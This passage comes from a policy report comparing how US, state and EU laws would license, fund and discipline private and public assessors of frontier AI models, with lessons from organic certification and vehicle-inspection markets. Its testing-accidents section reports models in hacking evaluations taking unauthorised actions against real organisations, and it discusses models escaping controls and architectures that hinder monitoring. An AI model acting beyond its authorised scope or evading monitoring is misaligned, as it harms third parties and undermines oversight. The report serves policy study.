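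The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that every element of the plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models the IVO assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. No plan could meet that standard if it is read literally, because an IVO can recommend corrections but cannot make a developer adopt them. The regulations would need to require something an assessor can deliver, such as a method that reliably finds inadequate safeguards.

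The bill's definition of "acceptable" is also demanding. Risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so an IVO might have to weigh faster drug research against the risk that the model helps terrorists. Specialist testing groups know the dangers but have much less practice estimating benefits.

Illinois requires less. James and Chase Malackowski, founders of an AI assurance company, write in The Korea Times that the state's only requirements for an auditor's qualifications are to follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including experience with technical experts in frontier model safety. Illinois has no licence, register or board to decide who meets this standard, so the developer is the first to judge whether its own auditor qualifies. The FRONTIER Act has a very similar clause for compliance auditors.

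The Malackowskis note that accounting firms know how to audit a company against a framework but have not yet built knowledge of frontier models into their methods. Specialist laboratories have that knowledge but mostly test models rather than audit companies. The Malackowskis' company would gain if AI assessment became a formal profession, but the gap they describe is real.

Customers will learn little about an auditor's competence from California's register. Under AB 1405, an auditor submits its contact details, the state laws it audits against, any certificates it holds and a description of its services of up to 500 words. It also submits a written procedure that names the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. Its team must have the skills each audit needs, but the agency does not have to test this before issuing a registration number.

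Under SB 813, the agency must consider whether an applicant for designation can assess AI risks, engages people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, objected in August that these criteria are insufficient. An applicant does not have to show minimum experience, a record of comparable work, accreditation by a recognised body or independently validated methods. The association fears that the state will endorse organisations of very different quality, and that customers and courts will trust them all.

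A California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysis described the IVOs in an earlier version of the bill as "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a system went beyond minimum compliance. The law kept the title of IVO, but amendments on 24 August removed a planned state commission and the instruction to develop the state standards for minimum compliance and advanced safety that would have given the title a clear meaning.

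The association is right that the text omits these tests, but the agency can still add all of them to its criteria. Requiring a set number of past assessments would also favour groups that developers have already invited to assess their systems. The association would prefer to rely on existing accreditation. It argues that AI auditing is too immature for a state scheme, but an accreditation body would face the same lack of settled methods. The association's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, whose products IVOs could assess, and it would rather companies did their own impact assessments.

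A practical examination might work better than a required track record. The agency could give every applicant the same company records with known breaches in them, or a model with a hidden dangerous skill, and see who finds the problem. Applicants would pass or fail on that result, regardless of how new or well known they are.

The EU's rules are more specific about staff. Article 31 of the AI Act requires a notified body to have enough technical, legal and scientific staff permanently available, with experience of the relevant kinds of AI. The body also needs enough in-house expertise to judge any work it contracts out. The FRONTIER Act would keep an IVO fully responsible for its subcontractors' work but does not expressly require the IVO to have the knowledge to check it.

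### Proof of independence

An applicant under the FRONTIER Act would have to be independent of the whole AI industry, which is stricter than independence from one client. It would report its funding sources and audit the ties of its staff and leaders. But IVOs would earn fees from the largest companies in that industry, so the regulations would have to define which income is compatible with independence. They would also have to cover past employment. King expects former engineers from major AI companies to help set up the new organisations. For example, someone who left OpenAI last year and still holds its shares would know the work well but should not assess OpenAI.

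California's AB 1405 sets more detailed rules. An auditor cannot take on an audit if it has a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it cannot audit its own work. It also cannot assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the law, has pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, Jefferson Public Radio reported. The law still allows auditors to accept reasonable pay from the client.

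An earlier version of the law barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after finishing an audit. The final text only forbids them from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and start negotiating a salary with the client days later.

Licensed accountants and their firms do not have to follow these independence rules if they comply with their own profession's standards. If the agency finds that one of them has broken the law, it notifies the state accountancy board, which investigates. This exemption spares accounting firms a second set of rules on independence, a subject they have dealt with for decades. But it also appears to excuse them from any further standards of independence or competence that the agency adopts for AI auditors. Two private assessors doing the same audit could then have different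 rules and different supervisors.

The AI Act is stricter than AB 1405 about consulting. A notified body must be independent of the company it assesses and of that company's competitors. It cannot help design, market or use high-risk AI systems, or sell consultancy that might compromise its judgement. Accenture, with its business ties to Anthropic, would struggle to qualify under such a rule. Under AB 1405, its eligibility would depend on whether those ties would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity.

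### Approved methods and scope

None of these American laws requires particular tests. Under the FRONTIER Act, each independent verification organization (IVO) would submit its own methods for approval, and those methods would have to meet minimum requirements in the regulations. Fathom welcomes the competition this allows, as Hadfield and Clark did in their plan for regulatory markets.

The drawback is that results may not be comparable. Suppose one IVO uses expert hackers to test a model for cyberattack skills, and another tests a different model with an automated benchmark. If only the hackers find a problem, the Under Secretary cannot easily tell whether the first model is more dangerous or its test was more thorough. A small set of shared tests in every plan would help, and IVOs could still add better ones.

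AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where appropriate ones exist, but few exist for frontier models. SB 813 directs the agency to accept audits prepared for other schemes, where feasible, if they meet its requirements. Mondaq suggests that companies already audited against ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard, could save money this way after checking what that audit leaves out. The agency should be careful not to accept such an audit in place of tests of the model.

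A licence can also limit its holder to certain kinds of work. English building inspectors register in classes, and an EU notified body's designation covers particular activities and types of system. The FRONTIER Act has one licence covering all catastrophic risks, from biological weapons to models that evade their developers' control. SecureBio would apparently have to become expert in all of them and in corporate governance, or work as a subcontractor to an IVO. Separate licences for separate risks would let more specialist groups become licensed themselves. They would also make it easier to reserve the most secret weapons tests for public evaluators, since the bill currently does not reserve them.

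### Duration and reporting

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor SB 813 requires assessors to reapply after a set term. AB 1405 charges a yearly fee but doesn't require a yearly test. Under open-ended permission, the regulator has to establish a fault before it can remove a mediocre assessor, whereas a fixed term requires the assessor to show at renewal that it still meets the standard. Scotland appoints its councils as building verifiers for six years at a time, but AI testing methods go out of date much sooner than that. Two or three years might be reasonable, although a shorter licence makes it harder for a new assessor to raise money and hire staff.

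Under SB 813, an IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report covers its standards and methods, relevant changes in its governance and funding, and any changes to its application. It does not have to include how many assessments the IVO carried out, how often it found problems or whether anyone later proved it wrong, though the agency could usefully ask for all three.

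The FRONTIER Act concentrates on IVOs' reports about developers. An IVO would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at least every six months. The report must describe the methods, any limits on the IVO's access, each deficiency and the recommended corrections, and a senior person at the IVO must certify that it omits nothing material. Both recipients get the report at the same time, so a developer has less chance to negotiate a bad finding out of it before the government sees it. However, the bill does not stop an IVO from discussing a draft with the developer, and the regulations probably should.

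Suppose an IVO delivers its report on 1 March. The developer has until 15 March to describe its corrections, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether they are adequate. By 31 March the developer must send the Under Secretary that opinion and a summary of the main findings, and publish a redacted copy of the report. If the IVO concludes in May that the model's new abilities have invalidated its finding, it has seven days to send a supplementary report. It must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

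The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, to reproduce a finding, check that a developer has made its corrections or follow up a serious incident. This power is useful, but the bill does not require a different IVO to do the extra assessment, even when the first IVO's work is in doubt.

### Suspension and revocation

California gives its agency discretion. Under SB 813, the agency's procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO must take account of failures to follow standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence. Before removing an auditor from the AB 1405 register, the agency must give written notice and a reasonable chance to correct or contest the problem.

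The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary less choice, because it calls for regulations that list the findings requiring revocation. An IVO would lose its licence for a misleading plan, a serious failure to follow the plan, a loss of independence, or methods that new technology has made obsolete. It would also lose its licence if a model it had verified failed to achieve acceptable risk mitigation, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and that the model failed because the developer did not make them.

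This rule gives an IVO a strong incentive to report weaknesses, because keeping quiet about one to please a client puts all its other clients at risk too. The Under Secretary would not have to prove that the IVO was careless, which is hard for an outsider to do. Fathom praises the power to revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field".

The same rule could keep good organisations out of the market, because it has no exception for failures that no competent assessor could have foreseen. Suppose a careful IVO has a 5% chance per client each year of missing a failure and losing its licence. With five clients and independent failures, its chance of losing the licence is about 23% in one year and 72% over five years. The 5% is invented, but the risk grows with each added client whatever the failure rate. The rule therefore discourages an IVO from taking on the extra clients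 that would make it less dependent on any one developer.

An IVO could try to protect itself by recommending every correction it can think of. The bill limits this tactic by protecting the IVO only if its recommendations were adequate and the developer ignored them. But a longer list would still be more likely to cover the eventual problem, and it would make it harder for the developer to tell which warnings matter.

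An IVO could also lose its licence without a disaster if a later assessment found that a model's safeguards had been inadequate all along. Two competent assessors could disagree about whether safeguards were adequate, because the standard depends on weighing benefits against risks. If only three IVOs were licensed, the Under Secretary might avoid finding the safeguards inadequate, since that would force a revocation and leave several developers without an assessor. The bill would shield IVOs from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm, but it would not protect their licences.

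Penalties milder than revoking a licence would be easier to use. The Under Secretary could limit an IVO to certain risks, stop it from taking new clients, or have someone review its next few reports. Revocation could then be limited to serious or repeated errors. The regulations must also cover circumstances that call for corrective action, which leaves some room for milder penalties.

After a revocation, an assessor's clients suddenly need a replacement, as Assent's did in England. Under the AI Act, a national authority that withdraws a notified body's designation must examine the effect on the certificates the body issued. Properly issued certificates can stay valid for nine months if the authorities confirm that the systems they cover pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and another notified body takes responsibility for those systems.

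The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent. If a developer's IVO lost its licence, the developer would apparently be in breach of its duty to retain one, and would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day until it found another. That would put pressure on the developer to hire whichever IVO was available, and on the Under Secretary not to revoke licences.

### The offices that would issue the licences

The FRONTIER Act creates the post of Under Secretary in one sentence of its definitions. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and the bill does not mention Senate confirmation. Within 180 days, the new office would have to set up confidential channels for reporting incidents and write regulations on safety frameworks, IVO licensing and which changes to a model or framework count as major.

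The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists no section that funds this work. The office that registers large developers could charge them a fee, but only to cover the cost of registration. According to King, an earlier draft gave CAISI a role in the IVO system and authorised $100 million a year. The new bill gives CAISI no such role, but King still wants Congress to invest heavily in its technical staff.

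As the text stands, the objection that the office is too weak looks right, although Congress could fund it in a separate law. A slow office would delay the whole scheme, because very large developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one that could take on clients. An office that licensed quickly without understanding the applicants' methods might do more harm, since developers could cite an IVO's federal licence as proof that its assessment was good.

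The California agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on its register of auditors, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), which analysed an earlier version of the bill. The upper figure equals CAISI's entire annual budget. The agency can charge registration fees to cover its reasonable costs, but if 100 auditors shared those costs equally, each would owe $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A small nonprofit could hardly afford that, so the state may need to base fees on auditors' size or pay part of the cost itself.

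The FRONTIER Act would require the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to report each year on how many IVOs hold licences, whether they can meet demand, what keeps others from entering the market and how independent they are of the AI industry. The first report would be due a year after the bill became law, only about six months after the licensing regulations, so few IVOs may be licensed by then.

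Connecticut has arranged for an outside evaluator, an institute at the University of Connecticut, to recommend whether to make its pilot permanent and whether to recognise other states' IVOs, according to Fathom. Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* reports that the pilot will last four years and that companies can earn seals of approval. Companies take part voluntarily, and those that pass gain evidence they can use in civil lawsuits. The volunteers will probably be the companies most confident of passing, so a high pass rate would be weak evidence that the assessors are good.

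Congress could also override some state rules. Trahan's office says the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers over third-party auditing, and cites the Illinois law as an example of what it targets. California's new laws mainly bind auditors, so they might survive. An IVO that also checked compliance with California law would then need both a federal licence and a state registration.

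### What each law leaves open

| Measure | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The applicant's plan, six-monthly reports and grounds for revocation | The licence's length, which ties to the industry are allowed, time for clients to find a new IVO, and the office's budget |
| California AB 1405 | Compulsory registration from 2029, rules on conflicts of interest, and removal after notice | Any test of competence at entry, and jobs with the client after the audit |
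| California SB 813 | Voluntary designation, topics the criteria must cover, and yearly reports | The criteria themselves, the length of a designation, and whether pure testing laboratories qualify |
| Illinois | A yearly audit from 2028 and a general competence clause | Who decides that an auditor is competent, and how to remove a bad one |
| Connecticut | A pilot with up to five organisations and an outside evaluation | How many companies will volunteer, and what follows the pilot |
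| Virginia | A study | Whether to license assessors at all |
| EU AI Act | Staff, independence, withdrawal of designation, and what happens to certificates | A fixed term for designation, and any licence for private assessors of general-purpose models |

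## Giving both kinds of assessor the same duties and powers

A licence allows a private assessor to work, but the law also has to specify what the assessor must do, what it can demand from a developer, and whether the same rules apply to a public evaluator doing the same job. Public and private bodies already work side by side in two US inspection systems. Organic certifiers follow the same rules whether they are public or private, and towing vessels can get the same certificate through either a public or a private route.

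### One rulebook for organic certifiers

Most American farms that sell organic food need a certificate from an accredited certifier, which can be a state agency or a private organisation. The United States Code's *Accreditation program* requires the US Department of Agriculture to accredit both on the same conditions, including sufficient expertise in organic farming. Accreditation lasts five years, according to the Code of Federal Regulations.

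eCFR's *General requirements for accreditation* sets the same duties for both kinds of certifier. An inspector needs at least 2,000 hours of relevant experience before a certifier can assign them a first inspection. A qualified colleague must watch each inspector at work at least once every three years, or every year if the inspector has less than three years' experience. Anyone who inspected a farm or reviewed its documents cannot decide on its certificate.

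Certifiers can charge only the fees they have filed with USDA. They must also accept every applicant in their field they have the capacity to handle. This prevents a private certifier from taking the easy farms and leaving the rest to the state. English councils have no such protection from private building inspectors.

eCFR's *Statement of agreement* requires private certifiers to accept three extra obligations in writing. They must hold the Secretary of Agriculture harmless for their failures, put up financial security to protect the farms they certify, and hand over their records if they close or lose accreditation. The financial terms make sense because a private firm can run out of money. The records rule should probably cover state agencies too, since an agency can also stop certifying, and its farms would need their files just as much.

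Giving certifiers the same duties did not guarantee that they worked the same way. USDA created the programme in 2002, and its Inspector General, who audits the department, reviewed it for the second time in 2010. That report, which Just Food quotes, called for stronger oversight of certifiers so that products would meet the standards "consistently and uniformly". USDA (2023) later issued a rule clarifying its power to act against a certifier or one of the certifier's offices. A regulator of AI assessors should have that power from the start, because the quality of a large firm's work may differ between its offices.

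### Two routes for towing vessels

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Inspection of Towing Vessels* (2016) gave owners of tugs and other towing vessels two ways to earn a certificate of inspection. The Coast Guard can inspect the vessel, or the owner can adopt a Towing Safety Management System (TSMS), a set of procedures for running the vessel safely, and have an approved private organisation check it. According to the Coast Guard's *Towing Vessel Inspections Under TSMS Option* (2026), the private organisation carries out audits and a yearly survey of the vessel. The owner still applies to the local Coast Guard officer for inspection, so the state keeps control of the certificate and uses the private organisation's work as evidence.

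A retired Coast Guard inspector wrote in MarineLink's *SubM* that many companies were choosing private organisations and many others were staying with the Coast Guard. The writer recommended the Coast Guard to clients, partly because its inspections cost nothing beyond the annual fee that every owner paid.

That fee was $1,030 by default, whichever route the owner chose, so an owner on the private route paid the Coast Guard the full amount and paid a private organisation as well. Equal fees favoured the public inspector because the private route gave the Coast Guard less work. In its 2022 proposal, *User Fees for Inspected Towing Vessels*, the U.S. Coast Guard said it was required to separate the fees and proposed a lower one for the private route. A 2023 rule with the same title made the separation final, seven and a half years after the rule that created the two routes.

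The duties differ too, since only owners on the private route must run a safety management system. This gives owners who want less paperwork a reason to choose the Coast Guard, and those who already run such a system a reason to go private. That may be harmless for tugs, but AI developers with a similar choice might pick the route that finds fewer problems, so the regulator should compare accidents under the two routes.

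### Minimum tests

If public and private assessors use different tests, a pass from one may mean less than a pass from the other. The FRONTIER Act would set minimum requirements for IVOs' assessments but wouldn't require the government's own scientists to follow them. Before formally finding that a model is an imminent danger, the Secretary of Commerce would have to apply any relevant test methods the Secretary had published. So an IVO could approve a model using the methods in its licence, and the Secretary could then find the same model to be an imminent danger using a method the IVO never had to apply.

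Public evaluators should have to run any tests that every IVO must run, and the rules should set a minimum time for those tests. Irregular, a private company that tests models for leading developers, typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. A public evaluator with 30 days could run the same tests much more thoroughly, yet the two reports might look alike.

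### Access and secrecy

Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, an IVO could demand timely access to a developer's unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose only narrow security rules that protect trade secrets and confidential business information. A compliance auditor would have a similar right of access, but the developer could restrict it more. The developer could stop the auditor from copying documents or limit note-taking, which would make it hard to compare an interview with a log read days later.

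Private assessors would no longer need the developer's consent to examine a model, but government testers still would, because the bill has no clause that gives public scientists access. The Under Secretary could read an IVO's report and supporting material, but if the Under Secretary doubted a finding, the only certain way to check it would be to order another private assessment.

Developers' own access rules can also exclude important subjects. Anthropic has agreed to give METR "employee-like access", but it tells staff not to share some categories of information, such as model architectures (the internal designs of its models). *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, reports that Anthropic considers these categories especially likely to leak. Rivals would certainly like to see the designs, but some designs let a model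 reason for longer without writing down its steps, which makes its behaviour harder to monitor. An assessor who cannot see the architecture may not be able to tell how serious this problem is.

The supervising regulator should list what assessors may not see and apply the same list to public and private assessors. It could allow two named people to read the most sensitive material in a secure room, which would leave fewer gaps than excluding the whole subject.

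Organic certification offers a workable model for handling sensitive information. Certifiers must keep their clients' business information confidential, but they must share what another certifier credibly needs for an investigation. The FRONTIER Act requires IVOs to keep unredacted reports and supporting material for at least five years, which would make a small nonprofit's server an attractive target for theft. The server's security would depend largely on what each client demanded. One security standard for every assessor, including government laboratories, would protect developers better. Developers also could no longer cite weaker security as an excuse to give one kind of assessor less information.

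### Reporting danger

The FRONTIER Act would set very different deadlines for people who learn of similar dangers:

| Who learns of it | What the bill requires |
|---|---|
| Developer | Tell law enforcement within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| IVO | Tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Compliance auditor | Report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to officials |
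| Government tester | No deadline |

The triggers differ slightly, but the differences do not justify the gaps. A compliance auditor who reads the monitoring logs may be the first outsider to notice that a model has escaped its controls, and should have to tell the government directly. Government testers would probably tell a minister quickly, but they might come under pressure to wait, for example if an announcement would embarrass the government or reveal a secret capability. A fixed deadline for telling the supervising regulator would make such a delay unlawful.

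### Accidents during testing

Assessors can create dangers as well as find them. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of several models when some of them took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), this happened in 10 of 122 test runs, and the institute's investigation found no resulting harm.

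The institute accepted that its choices had contributed. It had given the models open internet access and switched off developers' safeguards, both common in such tests, and it had not reconsidered the risk as models became more capable. It also had no dedicated live monitoring of the runs. A general security alert revealed the problem on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff then stopped every run within an hour. They briefed the National Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to Pinsent Masons.

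Irregular had a comparable problem when its staff unintentionally left internet access on in some evaluations and models attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target. Anthropic traced four incidents to evaluations built by a single partner. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. That rate cannot fairly be compared with AISI's because the tests and counting methods differed.

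The public body was more open about what had happened. AISI published the number of runs and unauthorised actions. The Record noted that Irregular did not give the total number of incidents in its post. Irregular said it had waited for its customers to comment first. A private assessor may have promised its customers confidentiality, so the law needs to make the duty to report an accident override any contract.

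However, AISI itself decided to be open about the incident and to have METR review it. It was still working out the review's scope with METR when it published its report. A developer would attract criticism for negotiating the scope of an investigation into itself, and the same objection applies to a public laboratory. The supervising regulator should appoint the investigator in both cases.

AISI has since said it will monitor tests as they run and require a reason for each grant of internet access. Those would be sensible legal duties for anyone who tests dangerous capabilities. The FRONTIER Act requires only developers to report incidents, so neither an IVO nor a government laboratory would have to report an accident in its own test. A safety code that applied only to licensed firms would not have covered AISI's accident either.

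### Developers' staff who talk to assessors

Staff often know about problems before tests reveal them. Two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, according to a letter from 20 House Democrats that cites The New York Times. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the letter. An assessor who had interviewed those employees might have learned of the weakness before the breach.

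Employees will be less candid if they fear for their jobs. OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the breach. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI suspected a leak about its model designs and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. OpenAI's security staff found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher whom METR had hired for the investigation. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the press.

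Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and he wrote that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says the company objected to how much he spoke to outside safety groups. Wang says the company cited access to an executive's email, and that she had asked it to remove that access. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders.

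OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR each had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprinted a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the company does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of the messaging app Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

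Outsiders cannot tell from this which account is right. But even a justified dismissal can frighten colleagues if they don't know which conversation broke the rules. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, and he wants companies to set clear rules for contact with auditors. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss staff for sharing safety information, and to answer their questions by 13 November.

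California's AI transparency law, SB 53, protects staff who disclose significant health and safety risks from frontier models, and the attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a company that does not comply, according to the Governor of California (2025). The law may not protect an engineer who tells an auditor that a monitoring tool was off for an afternoon, because that alone might not be a significant risk. The FRONTIER Act would let IVOs interview staff but has no clause protecting the staff they interview.

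The law could protect any truthful answer an employee gives a recognised assessor on a subject within the assessment, as long as the employee uses a channel the assessor provides. Companies could still dismiss someone for leaking to a competitor or a reporter, but they would have to give the regulator written reasons if the employee had recently spoken to an assessor. This rule would have covered Korbak's assigned work with METR. Private chats with Greenblatt would have been a harder case, because he also worked for Redwood Research at the time, though using an official channel would have avoided that dispute.

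A developer's staff need the same protection whether they speak to a public evaluator or a private assessor. If the law protected only conversations with officials, employees would tell only officials about problems, and a private assessor could approve the developer without hearing about them.

### Orders to stop

Private and public assessors can have the same duties without having the same power to shut a developer down. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other official, including the President, could do so on that ground by other means. An IVO or a government scientist who found such a risk would have to persuade the Secretary to act.

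The Secretary could issue a provisional order, usually after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order would take effect on delivery and last up to 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days, with renewals if the danger remained. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could face up to 10 years in prison.

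The case for giving private assessors a stop power is that they may be the first to see the danger. Referring it to an official takes time, and the official may know little about the model. England's review panel accepted a version of this argument when it recommended stop notices for private building inspectors. Also, under the FRONTIER Act, if an IVO found a model's safeguards inadequate but could not show that disaster was "imminent", the developer could still release the model.

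But a stop notice on a building site mainly affects one project, while an order against a frontier model could cut off millions of users and help rivals, some of which might be the assessor's clients. A private assessor might also avoid stopping a client that pays its fees, or stop too many models because the bill would revoke its licence for missing a failure. The decision should therefore stay with an official whom courts and voters can hold to account.

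A short automatic hold would deal with much of the delay. Any recognised assessor, public or private, could pause a release for up to 72 hours by sending the Secretary written evidence of a grave danger. The release would go ahead after the hold unless the Secretary issued an order. Developers would lose at most three days to a mistaken hold, and the regulator could discipline an assessor who used holds carelessly.

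### Prosecution and classified information

Prosecution should also remain with the government. The FRONTIER Act lets an IVO refer violations to the US attorney general and to participating state attorneys general, who decide whether to sue for penalties. Prosecutors have to weigh the strength of a case against other uses of public money, and a company whose revenue comes from the industry is badly placed to make that choice. Government testers should refer cases in the same way, so that nobody prosecutes a case based on a test they ran themselves.

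Access to classified information should depend on security clearance and need, whether the assessor is public or private. A provisional order based on a classified test would raise another problem. The bill would require the Secretary, at a hearing on the order, to show the developer all the information behind it, and that clause makes no exception for classified material. The government would have to reveal the test, rely on other evidence, or make sure that someone at the developer had clearance to see it.

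### Liability

The FRONTIER Act would protect a licensed IVO from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it had assessed. People could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused it. A business that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack would have no claim against the IVO, even if the IVO had deliberately falsified its report. Victims could still sue the developer.

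Some protection is reasonable, because few organisations would apply for a licence if missing one danger could bankrupt them. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. METR's $71 million in commitments would cover about 7% of a $1 billion loss.

But the immunity is broader than that problem requires, and it covers assessors unevenly. A compliance auditor, who needs no licence, would get no immunity. A specialist subcontractor would have all of an IVO's duties for its share of the work, but the immunity clause mentions only licensed IVOs. The most poorly funded groups could therefore face the highest legal risk.

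The bill does not mention liability for public evaluators either. Under general American law, people can sue the federal government for its employees' negligence, but not over decisions that involve policy judgement. A court might allow a suit over a botched test but not over a judgement about acceptable risk. Someone harmed after a careless test might therefore have a claim if the government ran it but not if an IVO did, or might have no claim in either case.

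Governments have several alternatives:

| Rule for a careless assessment | Who pays | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | The assessor, without limit | Small assessors could not survive one large claim |
| Negligence up to a cap, with compulsory insurance | The assessor's insurer up to the cap, and the developer if it is also at fault | Insurers have few past losses on which to base a price |
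| Immunity except for wilful misconduct | The developer, if it is at fault | A careless assessor risks little except its licence |
| Public compensation fund | Taxpayers or an industry levy | Assessors have less reason to be careful unless the fund can recover money from them |

A cap on liability with compulsory insurance looks best for most assessments. It would give assessors a financial reason to be careful without bankrupting them, and insurers would have a reason to ask how they work. The law could apply the same cap to public evaluators and let the government pay claims directly, since it doesn't need an insurer. Each assessor should pay only for its own share of the harm. Otherwise the public evaluator would have to pay the shares of private firms that had closed, as New Zealand's councils have done for bankrupt builders.

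## Who chooses the assessor and who pays

Under the main American proposals for IVOs, developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them, as AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out. Even an assessor with full access and strict legal duties may go easy on a client that can replace it next year.

### What leniency is worth

An assessor gains financially from leniency when the profit it keeps by pleasing its client exceeds the penalty for leniency multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose a developer pays an assessor $4 million a year, 30% of that is profit, and the developer will stay for five years if satisfied. Keeping the client is then worth $6 million in profit. If a strict report carries a 40% chance of losing the client, it costs the assessor $2.4 million in expected profit.

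If the supervising regulator catches 5% of lenient reports, the penalty has to exceed $48 million before leniency becomes a bad bet. If the regulator catches 25%, anything above $9.6 million will do. All these figures are assumptions, but they show which rules change the answer most:

| Arrangement | Profit at stake | Penalty needed if 5% is caught | Penalty needed if 25% is caught |
|---|---|---|---|
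| The developer chooses, and a contented client stays five years | $2.4 million | $48 million | $9.6 million |
| The same, but the developer also buys $20 million a year of consulting at the same margin | $14.4 million | $288 million | $57.6 million |
| The developer chooses, but must change assessor after three years | $1.44 million | $28.8 million | $5.8 million |
| A public body assigns the assessor and the developer has no say | None from fees | None | None |

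Few assessors could pay a $48 million fine. Losing a licence is a more realistic threat, and it would cost an assessor with five clients of this size $30 million in expected profit. That loss is enough to deter leniency towards one client only if the regulator catches more than 8% of lenient reports.

The calculation assumes an assessor that cares only about money. Many people who test AI models took the job because they worry about the models, and some clients want a report that others will believe. But the calculation also leaves out a second reward for leniency. An assessor who already knows what the report will say can save money by skipping the tests.

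### Vehicle emissions tests

Much of the best evidence on client-paid assessors comes from vehicle emissions tests, because governments keep records of millions of them. The driver pays for the test and wants to pass, while other people breathe the exhaust, so the driver has little reason to want an honest result.

Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, studied private garages that tested cars in California in 1992. Drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. In the long run, failing one more car a month cost a garage about $98 a month in inspection revenue and $47 in profit. An earlier paper on the same market, *Consumer Beliefs and Buyer and Seller Behavior in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, found that an independent garage that failed one more car a month did 5.6 fewer inspections a month.

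The garages were lenient, as one would expect. State officials also tested about 2,500 randomly chosen cars a year at the roadside, which gave Hubbard an independent benchmark. After allowing for differences between the vehicles, Hubbard concluded that private inspectors cut the failure rate from about 40% to about 20%. Some of that gap may not reflect leniency, because drivers at the roadside had no chance to prepare their cars. However, the leniency disappeared when new-car dealers tested recent models, whose owners had much less to lose from a failure because warranties covered the repairs.

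Chain stores and garages with many inspectors also failed more cars. Hubbard attributes this to individual inspectors there gaining less from keeping a particular customer happy. An AI assessor could weaken the same incentive by not tying anyone's bonus to whether a client renews.

Competition seems to make assessors more lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The effect was stronger for cars whose results were easiest to manipulate. New garages were the most lenient, probably because test prices were fixed, so they could not attract customers with discounts.

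The effect in New York was tiny, though. One more competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by less than 0.1 percentage points from a base of 93%, according to *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026). The paper's own study of Chile found a much larger effect. The Chilean government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each area, and about half the areas had only one. The researchers compared pass rates before and after a new firm arrived, using more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old.

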